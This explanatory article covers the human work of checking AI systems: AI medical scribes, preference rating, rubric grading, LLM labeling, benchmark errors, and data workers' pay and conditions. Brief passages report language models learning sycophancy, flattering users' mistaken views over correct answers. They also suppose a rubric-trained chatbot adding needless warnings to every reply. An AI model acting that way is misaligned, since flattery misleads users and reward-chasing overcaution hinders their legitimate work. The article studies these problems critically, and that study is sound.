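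For a note that normally takes five minutes, a 9.5 percent saving is less than half a minute. However, physicians with Nabla used it in only about 30 percent of their visits. If all of the saving came from those visits, it was roughly a minute and a half per visit. Physicians presumably chose the visits where they expected the software to help most, so using it for every patient might save less time per visit.

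Time spent on notes may also be the wrong measure. In another randomized trial from 2025, Majid Afshar and colleagues gave an AI scribe to 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin and found that their burnout scores improved. A physician who spends just as long on a note may still prefer checking a draft to starting with an empty page.

The UCLA trial mainly measured writing time and physicians' own experience, so it offers little evidence about billing codes. Still, there is good reason to expect AI scribes to affect coding. A tired physician may write down only the problem that brought the patient in, while an AI scribe can include the diabetes and kidney trouble also mentioned during the visit. Coders could then assign more codes, making the hospital's patients look sicker in the records, as in the sepsis example. If the patients really have these conditions, the new records are better.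 But anyone comparing records from before and after the scribes were introduced would have to allow for the change, and insurers might well have to pay more for the same care.

Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that the AI scribes' drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes. Language models have improved a great deal since the trial ended in January 2025, so mistakes may be rarer now, but the physician who signs the note is still responsible for it. A wrong word in a transcript is often easy to spot because the sentence makes no sense, whereas an AI scribe's draft reads smoothly even when something is missing. A physician who checks the draft right after the visit can notice that it leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. If she waits until the evening, after twenty more patients, she may have only the draft to go by, unless the hospital has kept the recording.

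## Verification: people who check models and machine-made labels

Physicians who use AI scribes check the drafts as a small part of their job, while other people check models' outputs for a living. They correct a voice assistant's transcripts, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or write down what a good answer must contain. Language models now do much of the ordinary labeling that people used to do, and people check those labels too.

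### Preparing, verifying and impersonating

In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) sorted the small tasks that people do for AI systems by where each task fits in production. They surveyed 908 workers on a French platform in 2018 and interviewed workers, platform owners and clients.

To prepare data for training, some workers recorded themselves asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways, and others circled the tomatoes in pictures of salads.

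Verification happens once a system is in use. A transcriber whom the researchers call J. spent six months listening to short recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant. She compared what she heard with the program's transcript, corrected the mistakes and tagged any noises that might explain them.

In impersonation, people stand in for a program. One start-up sold luxury travel recommendations that it attributed to AI, but a former intern said that workers in Madagascar did everything.

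People sometimes impersonate software for reasons other than fraud. The founders of Julie Desk, an email assistant that schedules meetings, answered every request themselves for eight months to learn which patterns to program. Afterwards the program got about 80 percent of requests right, and human operators corrected the rest and approved every reply. They both verified the program's work and filled in for it. Verification can also overlap with producing training data, since J.'s corrections could serve as new examples for training.

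A later study by some of the same researchers, *Where does AI come from?*, compared how companies organize this work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela. Preparation was common on open platforms, because a client who needs thousands of different voices has little need to trust any one speaker. Verification and impersonation went more often to companies with managed staff, or to chains of subcontractors, because the workers see confidential material or know things the client would rather hide. One person in France who checked a voice assistant for a US company worked through a Chinese platform, which had posted the job on a Japanese website. A Spanish firm handled recruitment, and an Italian firm managed the work from day to day.

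In one case of impersonation in the study, workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, watched video from "smart" cameras in French stores and spotted suspected shoplifters. The cameras supposedly did this automatically.

The researchers used online questionnaires in Latin America but visited offices in Madagascar, so the study can't show how common each arrangement is. Most of the fieldwork also took place before chatbots created a large new market for checking answers.

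### Choosing the better answer

In preference rating, a worker reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, which predicts which answers people will like.

The preference model gives every answer a score. The difference between two scores determines its prediction:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

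The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A's score is higher by 1, and 88 percent if it is higher by 2. When a worker picks A, a computer adjusts the preference model's parameters to raise A's score relative to B's. After many thousands of choices, the model can score answers that no worker has seen. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

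Developers ask workers to compare answers partly because people use rating scales differently. One worker may give an answer 7 out of 10 and another may give it 5, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. If both answers recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, the worker's choice still raises the score of one of them.

Workers often disagree. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI employed about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and any two of them agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. The formula can represent a divided vote. If 73 percent of workers prefer A, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 1. But a single score averages over people who want different things. If half the users like short answers and half like long ones, the chatbot may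 give medium-length answers that suit neither group.

Workers can also reward the wrong qualities. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken opinion over a correct one. A worker with a few minutes per task can judge an answer's tone much more easily than the accuracy of, for example, a tax calculation.

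### Scoring an answer against a list

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer must contain or avoid, usually with points for each. Suppose a patient writes that she is allergic to penicillin, that her dentist has prescribed amoxicillin, and that she wants to know whether she can take it. A physician might write this rubric, which a grader then applies to two answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
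|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that amoxicillin is a penicillin and tells her not to take it before speaking to the dentist or a pharmacist | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks what happened when she last took penicillin | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lists the signs of a severe reaction that need emergency help | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends a particular replacement drug without knowing her history | −4 | −4 | 0 |
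| Total | 10 possible | 4 | 8 |

A worker without medical training might well prefer Answer A, because it names another drug and so seems more helpful. With the rubric, the same worker can mark each line yes or no and reach the same verdict as the physician. A language model can also do the marking, which lets a developer score thousands of answers during training without paying a physician to read them.

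The physician also uses judgment in setting the points. If the penalty for recommending a drug were 1 point instead of 4, Answer A would get 7 and come close to Answer B. An answer that met every criterion except the most important one would still get 5 out of 10, although it could put the patient in the hospital. The physician could prevent this by giving zero to any answer that omits the warning.

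Rubrics reward only what their writers thought of. A chatbot trained on this one might learn to add emergency warnings to every answer, even ones about sunscreen. It would also lose no points for inventing a fact that the list doesn't mention. Someone therefore has to keep reading whole answers and adding criteria.

For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote rubrics with more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model does the grading.

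### Why developers turned to professionals

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in this industry for The Verge and New York Magazine. In the Chinese version of the investigation, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), Dzieza traces the demand for professionals to a weakness of ordinary ratings. Chatbots trained on them sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to test whether it works, so a model can improve by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so developers began paying professionals to define good work in enough detail that a grader could score it.

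Better models also make untrained checkers less useful. Anyone could spot the mistakes in an early chatbot's legal advice, but it may take a lawyer to find a clause in a newer model's contract that a court wouldn't enforce. Some projects accept only "stumpers", the workers' name for tasks that current models fail. Some workers have found these hard to write, including a retail specialist who asked models for inventory dashboards.

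Some tasks now imitate a whole workplace. The data company Mercor calls this "world-building". A team of consultants, bankers or lawyers gets email accounts and calendars and plays the staff of an invented company. In one example, the company is a mining firm considering whether to go into data centers. The team produces a hundred or more files, such as meeting minutes and financial forecasts. Another team uses the files to set difficult tasks for a model working inside that company, then writes rubrics and ideal answers.

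Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting platform for engineers and changed its business when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. It says about 30,000 professionals work on its projects each week. Its competitor Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, while Surge AI advertises lawyers who argue before the US Supreme Court. These figures come from the companies' own marketing and are hard to compare, since Scale AI may be counting everyone it could call on. The occupations vary widely. Dzieza mentions advertisements for chefs, private detectives and experts in the humor of young North American teenagers. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor has also hired poets to grade verse.

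The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers in October.

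In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models become more capable. The company's revenue is consistent with this so far, but about 91 percent of it came from companies that build the underlying models, so a change of method at a few of them could reduce demand quickly. Mercor seems to be preparing for such a change. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which designs simulated software environments where models learn by completing tasks. Some researchers think these environments could replace part of the human feedback, though someone still has to decide what counts as completing a task.

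### When a language model does the labeling

Many requesters now give simple labeling tasks to a language model. People first write a codebook that defines each label and gives examples, and they label some items themselves. The model then labels the whole collection. People check some of its labels, revise the codebook where they find mistakes, and run the model again.

Checkers can review a random sample of labels or pick out doubtful cases, such as those on which several models disagree. A random sample shows how good the labels are overall. If 1 percent of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5 percent chance of containing no mistakes, so a clean sample of that size is good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. But a clean sample doesn't help anyone improve the codebook, and doubtful cases are more useful for that.

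He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook with 29 labels for what a tutor does. The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six language models from different companies use it to label 6,595 things that tutors had said. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the models' votes:

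disagreement = −(sum of p × log₂ p) / log₂ 6

Here p is the share of the six models that chose a given label. The result is 0 if all six agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. If three choose one label, two another and one a third, it is about 0.56.

The experts then helped in three ways. They edited changes to the codebook that a language model had proposed, answered the model's questions about unclear rules, and labeled 60 difficult cases each with a written reason. After each exercise, a language model produced a revised codebook. The six models used every version to label another 4,032 utterances, which the experts had already labeled:

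| Codebook | Labels matching the experts' |
|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's proposals | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labeled difficult cases and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The experts helped most when they judged cases without seeing the models' answers. When they reviewed text that a model had already written, they hardly improved on the model alone. This is a reason for caution in workplaces where a person's only task is to approve a machine's draft, although each expert also spent less than an hour on the editing, compared with almost three hours on the labeling.

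He and colleagues conclude that this approach can shorten months of revision to days. That is probably too optimistic, because the two experts had already spent six months arguing about these labels and could draw on that when explaining their reasons. They also labeled the difficult cases last, after practicing on the other exercises. A newcomer's 60 explanations might be much less useful. The study also covered only one project, and even with the best codebook, about a third of the labels differed from the experts'.

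Models can agree on a wrong label, just as annotators can, so a requester who checks only the disputed cases will miss those mistakes. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many true cases of a label the models found with how often they were right to use it. On the ten labels where the models disagreed least, their score with the earliest codebook was still only 0.66.

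### Bangla comments and TED talks

For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 online comments in Bangla, and three graduate students voted on whether each was harmless or belonged to one of five kinds of hateful speech. None of the 17 language models tested met the study's standard for a "human-like" annotator. Several produced explanations that closely resembled the students' even when their labels were wrong, so a reviewer who reads only the explanation may approve a wrong label.

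The models were also inconsistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about 31 percent of its labels when the researchers told it to answer as a non-journalist rather than a journalist. Hasan and colleagues count such changes as bias, which is reasonable if the requester wants one answer for everyone. But human raters with different identities also label hateful comments differently, so a model that never changed its answer would imitate them poorly.

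Some of the failure may come from overlapping labels. One comment demanded that an official "be beaten with shoes" and thrown out of Bangladesh's cricket board. The correct label was "violence", but the comment is also offensive and harmful, which were separate options. The models' scores improved most when the researchers removed "offensive" from the list. The models, which included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also old by the time the study appeared in February. Current models may do much better, but they would need to be tested in Bangla because good results in English might not carry over.

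In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied how speakers in TED talks express opinions. The labels were "affect" for the speaker's feelings, "judgement" for assessments of people's behavior and "appreciation" for assessments of things. One student labeled the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as "appreciation", since years are things, and another labeled it "judgement", perhaps because people had made the years weird.

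The models applied the label "judgement" to only 16 to 22 percent of the sentences that a senior linguist had given that label, and often labeled them "affect" instead. The 24 linguistics students agreed with the linguist even less on this label, scoring 0.16 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, while the three models scored between 0.23 and 0.33. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the students' labels nor the models' are reliable enough to train other models. The comparison also depends on one linguist's reading of 440 sentences, and a second expert might have labeled some of them differently.

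### What models replace

Models can do much of the work of applying a rule once people have settled it. If a codebook classifies a person on a scooter as a rider, a model can apply that rule to a million pictures more cheaply than annotators can, and probably more consistently. People can then check only a sample and explain the difficult cases.

People still have to choose the rule, because it depends on what they want. A developer has to decide whether a car needs to tell riders from pedestrians, and only Bangladeshi readers can say what they find hateful.

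Other tasks, such as much of programming, have an automatic test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. People are needed mainly to make sure the test measures the right thing, and they often get this wrong.

### Mistakes in published tests

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller checked ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. A program flagged labels that looked unlikely, and Mechanical Turk workers then examined flagged items and confirmed about half as mistakes. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 percent in ImageNet's validation set, which had often served as a test set.

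If 3 percent of a test's labels are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will usually score 97 percent. A score of 99 percent would suggest that the model had learned the test's mistakes. Mistakes can also change which model looks best. On the mislabeled pictures, some smaller models matched the corrected labels more often than larger ones, perhaps because the larger models had learned the patterns in the original labeling errors.

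Tests written by experts have similar problems. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 collection of very difficult questions from specialists in many fields, allowed reviewers to skip fully checking an answer's reasoning if it would take more than five minutes. The research organization FutureHouse later estimated that 29 percent of the answers to the exam's written chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. The exam's creators estimated a rate of expert disagreement of about 18 percent in a similar group of questions. Even at the lower rate, small differences between models' scores in these subjects would be hard to interpret.

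Automatic tests of code can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after software developers had screened them for unfair tests. In 2026 OpenAI reexamined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set). Some tests rejected working solutions for not matching details that the problem never mentioned. The rate among the other 362 problems is presumably lower, since a model is more likely to fail a problem with a faulty test. The earlier screening had missed these flaws, and people noticed many of them only after models became good enough for their failures to look suspicious.

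### Who verifies the verifier

Companies that sell expert data forbid workers to use AI, because their clients are paying for human judgment. Many workers are strongly tempted to use it anyway. The time limit for the retail specialist's tasks fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Dzieza reports that she switched off the monitoring software, asked chatbots how to make her request harder for them, and then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human.

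How much harm this does depends on the task. If her request makes the model fail, it is still a useful test, whoever thought of it. The source matters more for a rubric. If the physician in the penicillin example had copied her criteria from a chatbot, the developer would be grading one model by another's criteria while believing a doctor had written them. The rubric might still be good, but the developer would have no independent reason to think so.

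Developers also use models as graders on purpose. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But it tended to favor long answers, and its choice could depend on which answer came first. A developer can check for the order effect by showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice. Swapping the order doesn't correct the bias toward long answers, and high agreement with people doesn't rule that bias out, because people may also favor long answers without good reason.

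Companies often respond by adding more reviewers. Some of the workers Dzieza interviewed write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use the rubrics to grade answers. An extra reviewer helps if she can find out something the previous one couldn't, for example by looking up a statute or running the code. If she has the same instructions and even less time, she will probably approve the same mistakes. As with labeling, hidden test items can show whether reviewers are missing mistakes. If a reviewer catches only 30 of 50 planted mistakes, her approval of the other answers is weak evidence that they are correct.

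## Why data work goes unseen and how it is paid

The public description of a model rarely mentions the people who checked it. Researchers often call such labor invisible, but they use the word for different situations. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argued that whether work is visible always depends on who is looking and what they accept as a sign of work.

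### Hidden workers, hidden skill and missing tasks

People sometimes see the product of work but not the worker. Star and Strauss discuss domestic servants whose employers act as if they were alone. Crowdworkers are in a similar position, because requesters see only labels arriving through a website. The workers in Madagascar who watched French stores for shoplifters were even better hidden, behind "smart" cameras.

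Other workers are in plain view, but people overlook their skill. Everyone on a hospital ward sees the nurses, yet much of their work goes unnoticed. Hospital coders and annotators at BPO companies have the same problem. A manager who sits a few meters from an annotator may know how many boxes she drew in an hour but not how she told riders from pedestrians. This also affects pay, because a client who thinks a task is simple won't expect it to cost much.

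A plan or budget can also leave out a task. Star and Strauss describe managers who rely on indicators and lose sight of whatever the indicators omit. The business case for the new Danish record system left out the medical secretaries' work correcting codes, although nobody had hidden the secretaries themselves. Companies that credit engineers mainly for models often overlook data cleaning in the same way.

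These situations call for different remedies. Naming annotators in a paper gives hidden workers some credit, but it would not give a secretary more time to correct codes. Visibility also has drawbacks. Star and Strauss warned that managers can use a detailed account of people's work to supervise them more closely. The annotators in India who reported their output every hour benefited little from being highly visible in this way.

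### What researchers report about their labelers

Scientific papers often omit who labeled their data and whether the labelers were paid. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) examined a random sample of 200 papers from almost 26,000 published between 2013 and 2018 in fields from medicine to the humanities. For 45 of the papers, people had produced new labels. Nineteen of these (42 percent) contained no information about who the labelers were, and 31 contained none about compensation. In the other 14, the labelers were the papers' own authors or volunteers, so none of the 45 reported paying anyone. Some of the 19 papers that didn't identify their labelers may well have relied on paid workers.

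Of the 141 papers that presented a new classifier, 39 did not state that people had made the labels, so Geiger's team had to infer it, for example from a mention of diagnoses in medical records.

Reporting has since improved, at least in research on language processing. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. They chose papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "human evaluation", and used a language model to extract the details. On 41 papers that people also examined, the model matched their final answers about 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as two people matched each other.

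| Detail | Missing, 2018–2021 | Missing, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| Whether they received any pay | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| How well they knew the language | 82.4% | 73.8% |
| Whether they had any training | 87.1% | 79.0% |
| Where they lived | 88.1% | 85.3% |

The low figures in the first row offer limited reassurance, because a single word such as "students" or "crowdworkers" counted as information. Papers gave a payment figure for only 31.8 percent of the recent tasks, though some of the other tasks were unpaid. The true rates of missing information may also be higher, because researchers who mention annotation in a title or abstract probably describe it more fully than others.

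In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist on which researchers report how they recruited and paid annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that it had a large immediate effect on reporting, which was already improving before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards. The checklist may mostly have formalized habits that were already spreading.

Papers also contained less detail about people who judged models' outputs than about people who built datasets. But if a paper's main claim is that one chatbot writes better poems than another, readers need to know whether the judges could read the language well.

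### From a piece rate to an hourly wage

Even a paper that reports a payment of ten cents per task doesn't tell readers what the workers earned. Suppose a worker finishes 60 such tasks in an hour:

1. Sixty tasks at ten cents each come to $6.00.
2. The requester rejects 10 percent of them and pays for 54, which leaves $5.40.
3. For each hour of tasks, the worker spends another 20 minutes looking for work and reading instructions. The $5.40 therefore has to cover 80 minutes, which makes $4.05 an hour.

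The general formula is:

hourly wage = (tasks per hour × pay per task × share accepted) / (1 + unpaid hours per hour of tasks)

The requester may honestly believe that the task pays $6 an hour, because the records show only the time between opening a task and submitting it. The requester would have to pay almost 15 cents a task to give the worker $6 for each hour she actually spends.

Kotaro Hara and colleagues (2018) measured this gap in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, using records from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser extension that logged their tasks. The median wage was about $2 an hour, including time spent searching for tasks and working on tasks that were rejected or abandoned. Only 4 percent of the workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. People who install such an extension may differ from other workers,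 and the records are about ten years old. Wages this low were possible because platforms treated workers as independent contractors, whom the minimum wage doesn't cover.

### Waiting for work and losing it

Waiting also lowers the pay of people with an agreed hourly rate. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent were paid for time when no tasks were available.

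A worker with the median pay and hours who also spends eight unpaid hours waiting earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, and 87 percent said they regularly received tasks without adequate training, which is bad for both the workers and the labels. Nobody has a complete list of American data workers to sample at random, and people with complaints may be the most likely to answer a union's survey, so the percentages are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

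In Kenya, some annotators have monthly salaries but still go through periods without pay. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on their working conditions, assessed the outsourcing company Sama in Kenya and Uganda. Sama did not let the researchers visit its offices or survey its whole staff, so they found 32 workers through unions, scholars, worker organizations and a public call on social media. Fairwork doesn't regard these workers as a representative sample.

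Sama paid its workers on time and above the minimum wage. Its lowest salary in Kenya, 30,805 shillings a month (about $238), was below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama's own estimate left out the cost of feeding a worker's family. One worker recalled that managers answered requests for higher pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit." The company gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years. Between contracts, workers went "on the bench", waiting without wages or benefits to learn whether Sama would take them back. Some worked longer hours and kept quiet about problems because they were afraid of being benched.

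Platform workers can lose their income even faster. Some of the Venezuelans in Miceli and Posada's study, who averaged about $20 a week, lost their accounts without learning why. In *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, Posada (2022) adds that such workers depend heavily on relatives and neighbors, whose support the platforms get for free. A platform can also leave a whole country. In March 2024, Rest of World reported that Scale AI's Remotasks platform had closed to workers in Kenya with little warning.

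### The gap between general and expert work

The $400 an hour that recruiters offered civil rights lawyers in October 2026 is almost 27 times the median in the American survey. This overstates the usual gap, because it compares an advertised rate for one profession with what ordinary workers reported earning. The gap can be much smaller within one project. In 2025, the *Guardian* reported that people who rated Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour for general work and $21 for specialist work.

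As developers turn to experts, pay depends partly on what other work a person could get. A lawyer with well-paid clients won't write rubrics for $15 an hour, while an annotator in Nairobi may have no better offer. The difference in pay is therefore a poor measure of the skill each task takes or how much it improves a model. A high rate also doesn't guarantee steady work, since a contractor's project can end as soon as the client loses interest.

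### The case for these jobs

Defenders of outsourcing argue that critics should compare these jobs with the ones that workers could otherwise get. The best evidence for this view comes from a randomized trial that Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) describe in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, the participants were 18 to 35 years old and had applied for Sama's training course. The researchers assigned 548 of them to training and a job referral, 286 to training only, and 281 to a comparison group.

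Vota (2026) summarizes the results in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Training with a referral raised monthly earnings by 37 percent and cut the unemployment rate by 10 percentage points relative to the comparison group. For women, the earnings gain was 60 percent. Training without a referral made no difference to earnings or employment after two and a half years, so the benefit seems to have come from access to the job, not the course. Sama's office paid about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

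The trial doesn't contradict Fairwork's findings, because it compares Sama's jobs with what young people in Nairobi would otherwise have earned, while Fairwork compares the pay with what a family needs. A job can be the best one available and still pay too little to support a family. The trial is strong evidence against the claim that workers would have been better off without Sama, but it can't show what Sama or its clients could have afforded to pay.

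Many workers also value the work's flexibility and accessibility, as respondents did in the Communications Workers of America survey. Someone who looks after a sick parent or can't travel to an office may reasonably prefer uncertain work at home to a better-paid job across town. They would still benefit from pay for waiting time, unless the platform responded by offering fewer people work.

Sama responded to Fairwork's findings with 22 changes or commitments. For example, it began counting compulsory meetings and corrections as paid time, and it promised that past complaints would not affect contract renewals. It also raised its lowest Kenyan salary by about 2 percent. Sama had made similar promises before. Its score rose from 0 to 5 out of 10 in 2023 after it announced 24 changes, but two years later the researchers could not confirm seven of them, and the score fell to 3. Fairwork awards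 a point only when it has enough evidence, so a missing point doesn't prove that conditions were bad. But Sama itself had kept the researchers from collecting more evidence.

### The end of Sama

An outsourced worker's job also depends heavily on a client she may never meet, as happened at Sama. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, hired Sama in 2017 to label data and later to moderate posts. In 2019, moderator Daniel Motaung tried to organize a union and lost his job. Vota cites a report that the dismissal letter accused him of putting Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

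Motaung sued both companies in 2022. Sama stopped doing content moderation the next year, cutting about 200 jobs, and more than 180 other moderators went to court. A Kenyan psychiatrist later diagnosed over 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. That is a large number for a single workplace. It doesn't show how common the disorder was among all moderators, because people who sue over psychological harm are more likely than their colleagues to have suffered it.

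The annotation work continued until 2026, when Swedish journalists reported that workers in Nairobi were labeling private footage from Meta's camera glasses. HapaKenya (2026) reports that Kenya's data protection office confirmed an investigation on March 31. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, saying that Sama did not meet its standards. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work but failed. The layoffs affected about a third of Sama's Kenyan workforce.

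On November 9, 2026, *TIME* reported that Sama was closing down and selling its assets, based on a letter from the company to its creditors (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama cited lawsuits, which may well have been expensive, but it had also just lost a contract that supported more than 1,100 jobs, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

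The closure limits how far the randomized trial's results apply to the long run. Some participants who had left Sama were still earning more at the end of the trial, which suggests that other employers valued their experience. But they left one at a time, while Sama was hiring. As Vota points out, nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month.

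It also makes compensation harder to get. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another group of moderators is demanding about $28 million from Meta and Sama. HapaKenya reports that claimants in the Kenyan cases are seeking a total of over $1.6 billion. A company in liquidation may have little left to pay them with, so their compensation depends largely on whether the courts hold Meta responsible. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not based there and had not employed the moderators. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the cases against Meta to go ahead, but it did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything.

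The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on technology in Africa, wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and stricter rules for outsourcing. It argues that workers now have to pursue a contractor while another company benefits from their work (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). Most of the people in these lawsuits were moderators, but annotators often work under the same arrangement, so a ruling against Meta could help them too.

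### Workers' organizations and platform rules

Data workers have also begun to investigate their own workplaces. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Milagros Miceli and other researchers launched in 2024, workers from several countries choose the questions, talk to colleagues and publish the results as essays, films and podcasts. They can reach people who would not respond to an outsider. The project has produced detailed accounts of pay, bans and distressing material, but it does not estimate how common these experiences are. Its effect on wages is unknown.

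Kenyan annotators founded the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, which campaigns for better pay, proper contracts and mental health care. It and several similar groups in Kenya have made the work much more visible, but bargaining is harder. By late 2025, Sama's policy allowed workers to join unions, but the company had not recognized any independent workers' body or begun negotiating a collective agreement. Workers on short contracts told Fairwork that they feared losing their jobs if they organized.

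Fairwork reports that in 2025 Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that might limit outsourcing companies' liability for violations of workers' rights. Thirty-five workers challenged the bill in court. The government hopes outsourcing will create a million jobs, and it may worry that stricter rules would drive clients to other countries.

The European Union has gone further for people who work through platforms. Its Platform Work Directive gave member states until December 2, 2026, to adopt national rules. If the facts suggest that a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must explain the decision in writing.

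These rules would have helped Juan, the Venezuelan whose platform banned him without giving a reason, if he had lived in Spain. The directive covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect people elsewhere who label data for European companies. Employee status would also do little for annotators like those at Sama, who were already employees on short contracts. Their pay depends more on the contracts between clients and suppliers. Fairwork has therefore started certifying companies that write its standards into those contracts. This could work if large clients take part, but a client can still replace a supplier whose prices rise.

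### Standards for academic requesters

University researchers are a small part of the market, but they can change their own practices without a new law. In 2014, Mechanical Turk workers used a forum called Dynamo to write guidelines for researchers who post tasks, asking them to identify themselves, estimate honestly how long tasks take, pay fairly and promptly, and not reject work without good reason. *Responsible Research with Crowds* (Silberman et al., 2018) makes a similar case and calls for paying workers at least the minimum wage.

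A requester who wants to follow such a rule has to time the task with real workers, since a research team that already knows the instructions will be faster. Mark Whiting and colleagues (2019) automated part of this in *Fair Work*. Mechanical Turk workers reported how long a task had taken, and a script calculated their effective wage and paid a bonus if it fell below $15 an hour. In the earlier example, a worker who reported all 80 minutes would have received another $14.60. The site they wrote the script for has since closed, but requesters on other platforms could do the same.

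It is less clear which country's minimum wage should apply. The median in the American survey, $15 an hour, is more than ten times what Sama's lowest-paid Kenyan staff earned. The Association for Computational Linguistics asks researchers to consider whether pay is adequate for the country where annotators live. Judging pay by local standards avoids paying Americans a wage they can't live on, but it lets requesters save money by hiring people in poorer countries for the same work.

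Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers to include pay, recruitment, training and several other details for every annotation task. Readers could then notice an implausibly low rate, but only if researchers also state how long the work took. These details would also cover people whom the platform guidelines miss, such as students, who may find it hard to ask for payment when they label data for the professor who grades them. Crowdworkers' share of the tasks fell from 46.7 percent in the study's earlier period to 25 percent in the later one, while the share that went to groups such as students, experts and hired assistants rose from 32.2 to 53.1 percent.
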